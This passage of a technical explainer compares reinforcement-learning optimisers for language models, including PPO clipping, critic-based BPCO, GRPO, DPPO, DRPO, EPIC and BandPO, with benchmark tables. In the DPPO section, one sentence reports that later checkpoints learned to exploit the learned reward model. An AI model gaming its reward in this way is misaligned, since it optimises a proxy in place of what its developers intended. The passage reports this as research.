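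Çağatan and colleagues also ran RLHF on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their baseline combined RLOO's advantages with PPO's clip, which shows how loosely the field uses these methods' names. The table compares this baseline with the version that uses the quadratic penalty. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answers, and the AlpacaEval figure corrects for their length. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions.

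| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 6.5 | 5.2 | 59.6 |
| RLOO advantages, clipped | 21.8 | 7.3 | 47.0 |
| RLOO advantages, quadratic penalty | 20.1 | 11.3 | 55.6 |

Both versions improved greatly on Arena-Hard, but on IFEval the clipped version lost almost 13 points and the unclipped one lost only 4. The two objectives have the same gradient when every ratio is 1, so how a program limits updates can matter in RLHF once it takes more than one step on a batch. This qualifies the claim that updates in RLHF are too small to need attention. It also gives little support to PPO, since the unclipped version did better on IFEval.

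### The case for a critic

The evidence against critics comes mostly from short answers and from critics that may have been inaccurate. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they reach an answer, and methods such as RLOO and GRPO give every token the same advantage. If a mistake halfway through a solution leads to a wrong answer, the correct steps before it are penalised as much as the mistake. A good critic could distinguish them using one answer per prompt, whereas group methods may need 16. At that group size, 1,024 answers would cover only 64 prompts, compared with 1,024 prompts for a critic-based method.

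In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (August 2026), Qi, Zhou and Lee investigated why critics so often fail in practice. They published a training recipe, BPCO, after testing its parts one at a time. They began with 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve. A sound training method should reach a reward of nearly 100% on such a small set, so failure would indicate a fault in the method.

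In this test, PPO's reward rose at first and then collapsed, even with λ = 1 and only four gradient steps per batch. Training became stable when the researchers replaced PPO's limit on the probability ratio with a limit on the absolute change in a token's probability. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, because the critic's errors then entered the advantage estimates. This agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding about λ, although the tasks were quite different.

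Qi and colleagues then fixed the critic itself. The reward for a problem was 0 or 1, but an ordinary critic can predict any number, and theirs predicted values well outside that range. They added a function that keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, and trained the critic to predict the actual final reward instead of a target based partly on its own earlier predictions.

They also stopped rescaling the advantages to a fixed spread in every batch. As a policy approaches a perfect score, its advantages and updates should shrink towards zero, but rescaling magnifies the remaining noise. Xu and colleagues had listed the same kind of rescaling among the most important parts of good PPO. Both findings may be right, because Xu and colleagues trained on other tasks, where the policy was probably much further from a perfect score.

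The last change was to make λ depend on the length L of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αL), with α = 0.4.

With a fixed λ of 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.00004 in the advantage of a token 1,000 steps earlier, so that advantage consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the formula raises λ to 0.9975, which increases the weight to about 0.08. The weight stays nearly the same for longer answers.

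Qi and colleagues compared BPCO, the finished recipe, with Dr. GRPO. Both methods used the same total number of answers, with 16 per prompt for Dr. GRPO and one for BPCO. BPCO did better on about 40,000 mathematics problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It also did better with one of two 30-billion-parameter models and about equally well with the other. On open-ended prompts, where a language model graded the answers against written criteria, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

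A second baseline had a critic and most of the same improvements, but it did not limit the critic's predictions and still rescaled advantages. With one of the larger models, its accuracy on competition problems stopped improving after the first 100 steps. These two differences separated a critic that beat the group method from one that barely worked. An experiment that tests only one critic-based implementation, as Ahmadian and colleagues' did, is therefore weak evidence about critics in general.

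Because the critic is used only during training, it can also use information that the policy lacks, such as the correct answer to a problem. The extra information sped up learning on both the large and small datasets. It also improved accuracy on new problems with the large dataset, but with the small one, that accuracy began to decline earlier.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and tasks graded against criteria, and that the critic needs extra memory and computation even when the methods generate the same number of answers. All the methods in the main comparison used the limit on absolute probability changes, so the results concern the critic and cannot justify PPO's clip. The tasks also had long answers or known reward ranges. In early RLHF, answers were shorter and learned rewards had no fixed range, so the same recipe might have helped less.

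### What developers report using

No single method has replaced PPO. Lambert describes GRPO as popular for reasoning tasks since DeepSeek released its R1 model. He also lists the methods that several developers have reported:

| Model | Method | Relation to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | PPO | Clip and critic |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | GRPO | Clip without a critic |
| Kimi k1.5 and Apple's foundation models | Variants of mirror descent policy optimisation | A different way of optimising the policy |
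| Cohere's Command A | Contrastive policy gradient | A generalisation of the basic policy gradient and a relative of DPO |

Ahmadian and colleagues made their case for simpler methods while working at Cohere, which later used a descendant of one of those methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published much less about the optimisers behind their current flagship models, so PPO may be more common there than the table suggests.

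As with the early adoption of PPO, a developer's choice of algorithm may reflect familiarity or convenience as much as a careful comparison. But these models are direct evidence that a developer can train a capable language model without PPO's critic. DeepSeek's models are weaker evidence about whether clipping is needed, because GRPO retains it.

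## When the ratio misjudges the size of an update

GRPO dropped PPO's critic but kept its clip, so both methods measure the size of an update by the ratio ρ of one sampled token. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them improbable at any given point, so the ratio can be a poor guide to how far the policy has moved.

### A rare token and a common token

With ε = 0.2, suppose a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003. Its ratio is 3, far outside the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, so a positive advantage no longer gives it any gradient. Clipping took effect as soon as the probability passed 0.00012. Suppose another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is about 0.81, just inside the range, so a negative advantage keeps pushing it down.

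The first change altered the token's probability by 0.0002 and the second by 0.19. After the second change, the model writes a different token 20% of the time instead of 1%. If the remaining tokens keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence is about 0.00009 for the first change and 0.18 for the second, which is about 2,000 times as large. Clipping stops the tiny change but lets the large one continue. When a common token becomes more probable, clipping may never act, because a token that starts above 0.83 would need a probability above 1 to reach a ratio of 1.2.

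Low-probability tokens are sampled often enough to matter. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, sampled text from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that 7.8% of the tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often while training a smaller model on mathematics. The lists include many numbers and mathematical symbols, as well as words such as "Wait" and "Since" that often begin a new step of reasoning. Qi and colleagues conclude that clipping interferes with tokens essential for solving problems. But the lists also include "the" and the comma, so they partly reflect which tokens are common in any text.

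### One sample of total variation

Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, directly measures how much probability the update moves. It is 0.0002 for the change to the rare token and 0.19 for the change to the common one.

Qi and colleagues criticise PPO for using a single sample in place of an average. The total variation distance between the old and new policies is half the average of |ρ − 1| under the old policy, but PPO's clip only checks whether |ρ − 1| exceeds ε for the sampled token.

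The common token shows how noisy a single draw can be. Its own |ρ − 1| is 0.19. The other tokens together rose from 0.01 to 0.20, a ratio of 20, so their |ρ − 1| is 19. The average is

0.99 × 0.19 + 0.01 × 19 ≈ 0.38,

and half of that is the correct distance, 0.19. But 99 draws in 100 give 0.19 and the other gives 19. The standard deviation is about 1.9, five times the average. Yao and colleagues derive the general formula for the variance, which has no upper limit because one of its terms divides by the old probability of each token.

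In this example, the tokens that gained probability have ratios far outside the clip range, but the batch seldom contains one of them. Qi and colleagues accept that a one-sample estimate may be good enough in classical tasks with few actions.

### How samples become stale

A limit on policy change matters only if the policy being trained differs from the one that generated the answers. In current training the two differ for several reasons, one of which is that each batch is used for several update steps. In their largest experiments, Qi and colleagues split each batch of 256 prompts into minibatches of 32, so the eighth step used answers from a policy that was seven updates old.

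Another reason is that generation often runs alongside training. Some machines generate answers while others update the model, so neither group has to wait. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *EPIC* that this improves efficiency but means the model trains on answers from outdated policies.

The third reason is that developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even before any update, when their parameters are identical. The differences come from rounding and small implementation details. They tend to be larger with low-precision number formats and in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Some developers therefore record which subnetworks the generation program used and make the training program use the same ones, a technique called routing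 replay.

The earlier result that PPO with one step on the full batch equals the basic policy gradient holds only if the two programs agree. It relies on every ratio starting at 1, and a mismatch makes the ratios differ from 1 before the first training step.

### Why the uncorrected gradient is biased

Let π(a) be the probability that the training program gives an action and g(a) the probability that the generation program gave it. The basic policy gradient should average over π, but its samples come from g:

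wanted: Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) A(a)

obtained: Σ g(a) ∇ log π(a) A(a).

If g gives a token a probability of 0.003 and π gives it 0.001, the token appears in the data three times as often as it would under π, so its gradient gets three times the weight it should. A larger batch reduces noise but not this error. Weighting the sample by ρ = π/g, here one third, corrects the error.

When actions are not drawn from π, the choice of baseline affects the expected gradient as well as the noise. The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged requires ∇ log π to average zero, which holds only for actions drawn from π. In the two-action policy, it averages g − p, where g is the good action's probability in the program that samples actions and p is its probability in the program that computes the gradient. Suppose both actions now earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn, but p is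 0.50 and g is 0.52. Without a baseline, the method still raises the probability of the action previously called good, with an average gradient of 0.02. A baseline of 1 removes this error.

For a whole answer, the current token's ratio corrects only part of the bias, because the generation program also produced the text before that token, and the new policy might produce that text more or less often.

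### A collapse without a limit on updates

Correcting each token's weight did not keep training stable in experiments by Qi and colleagues. Like the work on BPCO, they tested on a small set of mathematics problems that the model could already solve. Each batch contained eight answers to each of 64 problems and was used for four gradient steps. One method weighted every token by its full ratio but placed no limit on updates. The mismatch between the two programs' probabilities grew during training until performance collapsed. The same happened with CISPO, which caps each token's weight but, like V-trace in the robot experiments, never removes its gradient.

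To locate the cause, the researchers looked for the weakest rule that prevented the collapse. They ignored a token only if its advantage was negative and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although such tokens made up at most 0.5% of the updates. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again. They suspect that punishing a token the model considers likely can damage what it learned before reinforcement learning.

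The experiment is strong evidence that training needed some limit, even at a very low learning rate, but weaker evidence against PPO's particular limit. Any token whose probability falls by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so the ordinary clip would also have blocked all these updates if it used the generation program's probabilities in the denominator.

Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software instead of using the original ones, and clip relative to the recomputed values, which hides the mismatch. Training with this version of clipping collapsed in the test. A new method that had been stable also collapsed when the researchers made it use recomputed probabilities. Using the original probabilities also reduces the computation needed for training by about a quarter.

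### Limiting the change in probability

That new method is divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO). It keeps PPO's one-sided design, in which a sample loses its gradient only if its advantage would push the token further from its old probability. In its main version, the limit applies to the absolute change,

|π(a) − π_old(a)| ≤ δ,

with δ set to 0.15 or 0.2. The rare token that rose from 0.0001 to 0.0003 keeps its gradient under this rule. With δ = 0.15, the common token that fell from 0.99 to 0.80 loses it. A second version uses KL divergence with a limit of 0.05.

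Comparing the full distributions would take too much memory, so DPPO compares only the probability of the sampled token and the combined probability of all other tokens. This can underestimate the change, because DPPO, like PPO, misses probability that moves between tokens absent from the batch. A version that tracked the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same, so the simplification seems to do little harm in practice.

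DPPO also has no guarantee of improvement at its usual settings. Qi and colleagues prove that the true gain is at least the surrogate's gain minus

2mT(T − 1)d²,

where m is the largest absolute reward, T is the maximum answer length and d is the largest total variation at any token. For answers of 1,000 tokens with rewards of 0 or 1, a d of only 0.001 already gives a deduction of about 2, which is more than any policy can gain. As with TRPO, the theory motivates the method but the experiments have to justify it.

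Five larger experiments compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO on about 13,000 mathematics problems, using models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. GRPO used Clip-Higher, which raised its upper clip bound to 1.27. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO in all five. GRPO collapsed in one experiment and CISPO in another.

In four of the five experiments, the main version of DPPO let any token lose up to 0.2 of probability, while GRPO let a token lose 20% of its old probability, which can never be more than 0.2. DPPO was therefore no stricter than GRPO about common tokens that became less probable, and it would have let the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 continue. Its gains probably came mostly from allowing larger changes to the probabilities of less probable tokens.

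Another experiment supports this. When the researchers turned off GRPO's clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster. Removing both the upper and lower bounds for these tokens worked better than removing either one alone. Removing only the upper bound helped little. Removing only the lower bound sped up learning at first, but the model's answers then lost variety and its reward fell.

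DPPO also did better with a learned reward model, a setup closer to early RLHF. The table gives the results for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 59.4% | 69.4% |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% |

These scores come from step 150. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen from 51 to 70, but later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval. They had learned to exploit the reward model, which a better limit on each update doesn't prevent.

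### Ratios of longer stretches of text

A limit on single tokens can also miss changes that build up along an answer. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.05, none is near the clip bound of 1.2, but the whole answer has become 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 times as probable.

One method, GSPO, clips the ratio of the whole answer. This can detect the change accumulated across tokens, but it can also remove the gradient from every token at once, including those that came before most of the change.

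EPIC uses the ratio of the prefix, meaning the text up to and including the current token. The choice has a theoretical basis. PPO's surrogate corrects the frequencies of actions but leaves the states with their old frequencies. In a language model the state is the text so far, so the program can calculate how much more or less often the new policy would reach it. Li and colleagues show that weighting by the prefix ratio gives the exact difference in performance,

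J(new) − J(old) = E_old[ Σ ρ_prefix · A_old ],

where ρ_prefix is the product of all the token ratios up to that point.

Such products can become extremely large or small, so the practical method takes their t-th root for a prefix of t tokens, which turns 131 back into 1.05 in the example. It sets the clip range using

ρ_prefix − 1 − log ρ_prefix,

whose average over the old policy's text is the KL divergence between the old and new policies' prefixes. The allowance grows with the length of the prefix and is wider for improbable text. Taking the root and restricting the gradient to the current token both depart from the exact formula.

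In a test with very stale data and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, EPIC beat GSPO by 6.5 percentage points. Methods with routing replay were about as accurate as EPIC, so its main advantage over them was lower memory use. With EPIC, the program that coordinates training used 77.5% less memory than with one kind of replay and 93% less than with another.

### Penalties and adjustable clip ranges

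Divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), which Yao and colleagues propose, limits the same quantity as DPPO but replaces the cut-off with a penalty. Its objective is

ρA − ( |A| / 2δ ) π_old(a) (ρ − 1)².

DRPO multiplies Xie and colleagues' quadratic penalty by the token's old probability. Without that factor, and with ε = 0.2, the gradient for the rare token that rose to 0.0003 would reverse and become nine times as strong. With the factor and δ = 0.15, the gradient keeps 99.9% of its strength. For the common token that fell to 0.80, the older penalty leaves 4% of the gradient, while DRPO reverses it and pushes the token's probability back up.

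In six experiments, DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of every competing method. GRPO and the older penalty often collapsed in the low-precision settings. Training without a limit sometimes worked well, but its accuracy declined in three of the six experiments, in one case from 0.25 to 0.17. The paper reports a puzzling threshold of 12.5 for DRPO. If that is δ in the formula, the penalty changes each gradient by at most 8% and never reverses one, so it barely limits updates. If it is the coefficient 1/(2δ), then δ is 0.04, which is more plausible.

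Other researchers kept PPO's clip but made its range depend on the token's old probability. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the range from a chosen limit on a divergence. With total variation, the bounds are 1 ± δ/π_old(a), the same as DPPO's. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides by the square root of the old probability instead. Both methods give rare tokens more room than PPO does, but the amounts differ widely. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 under PPO before clipping acts, to 0.024 under *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, and to 0.16 under DPPO or BandPO with total variation and δ = 0.15.

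| Method | What it limits | What happens beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | Ratio of one token | Gradient stops |
| CFPO | Ratio of one token | Penalty pulls the policy back |
| BandPO and RIPO (Cai and colleagues) | Ratio of one token, with a wider range for rare tokens | Gradient stops |
| DPPO | Change in one token's probability, or a KL divergence | Gradient stops |
| DRPO | Change in one token's probability | Penalty pulls the policy back |
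| GSPO | Ratio of the whole answer | Gradient stops for the whole answer |
| EPIC | Ratio of the text so far | Gradient stops |

CFPO, the clipping-free method of Çağatan and colleagues, was stable on reused answers, but Yao and colleagues saw collapses with the same penalty. This conflict may be due to differences in the models and number formats, since the collapses were worst at low precision, where ratios for rare tokens are least reliable.

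### Where clipping still keeps up

Ratio clipping often matches its replacements, although some of these results make it look obsolete. CFPO's final accuracy was no higher than GRPO's. In RLHF without a reference penalty, CFPO scored 22.5 on Arena-Hard and the clipped method scored 22.1.

Li and colleagues' BandPO experiments show how much the comparison can depend on tuning. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on three mathematics competitions.

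| Method | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ordinary clip | 17.57 | 49.04 |
| GRPO, raised upper bound | 20.47 | 48.37 |
| BandPO, KL limit 0.03 | 20.38 | 50.05 |
| BandPO, KL limit 0.05 | 22.00 | 51.44 |
| BandPO, KL limit 0.10 | 20.33 | 50.59 |

With the smaller model, clipping with a raised upper bound did as well as BandPO at two of the three settings, and BandPO did better only at the third. The researchers tried only one raised bound, so a search over ε might have narrowed the gap. With the larger model, BandPO did better at every setting, beating the ordinary clip by 1.0 to 2.4 points.

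BandPO changed which tokens lost their gradients. On the smaller model it clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, but almost none of them were rare tokens with positive advantages. The policy's entropy ended at about 0.2, compared with about 0.02 with GRPO, so the model continued to produce more varied answers.

Almost all the evidence for the replacements also comes from the people who proposed them. Four of the DRPO paper's six authors had worked on DPPO. Most of the experiments involve mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Developers of large models have not settled on one approach. According to Li and colleagues, Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO's whole-answer ratio, while DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 still clip each token's ratio.
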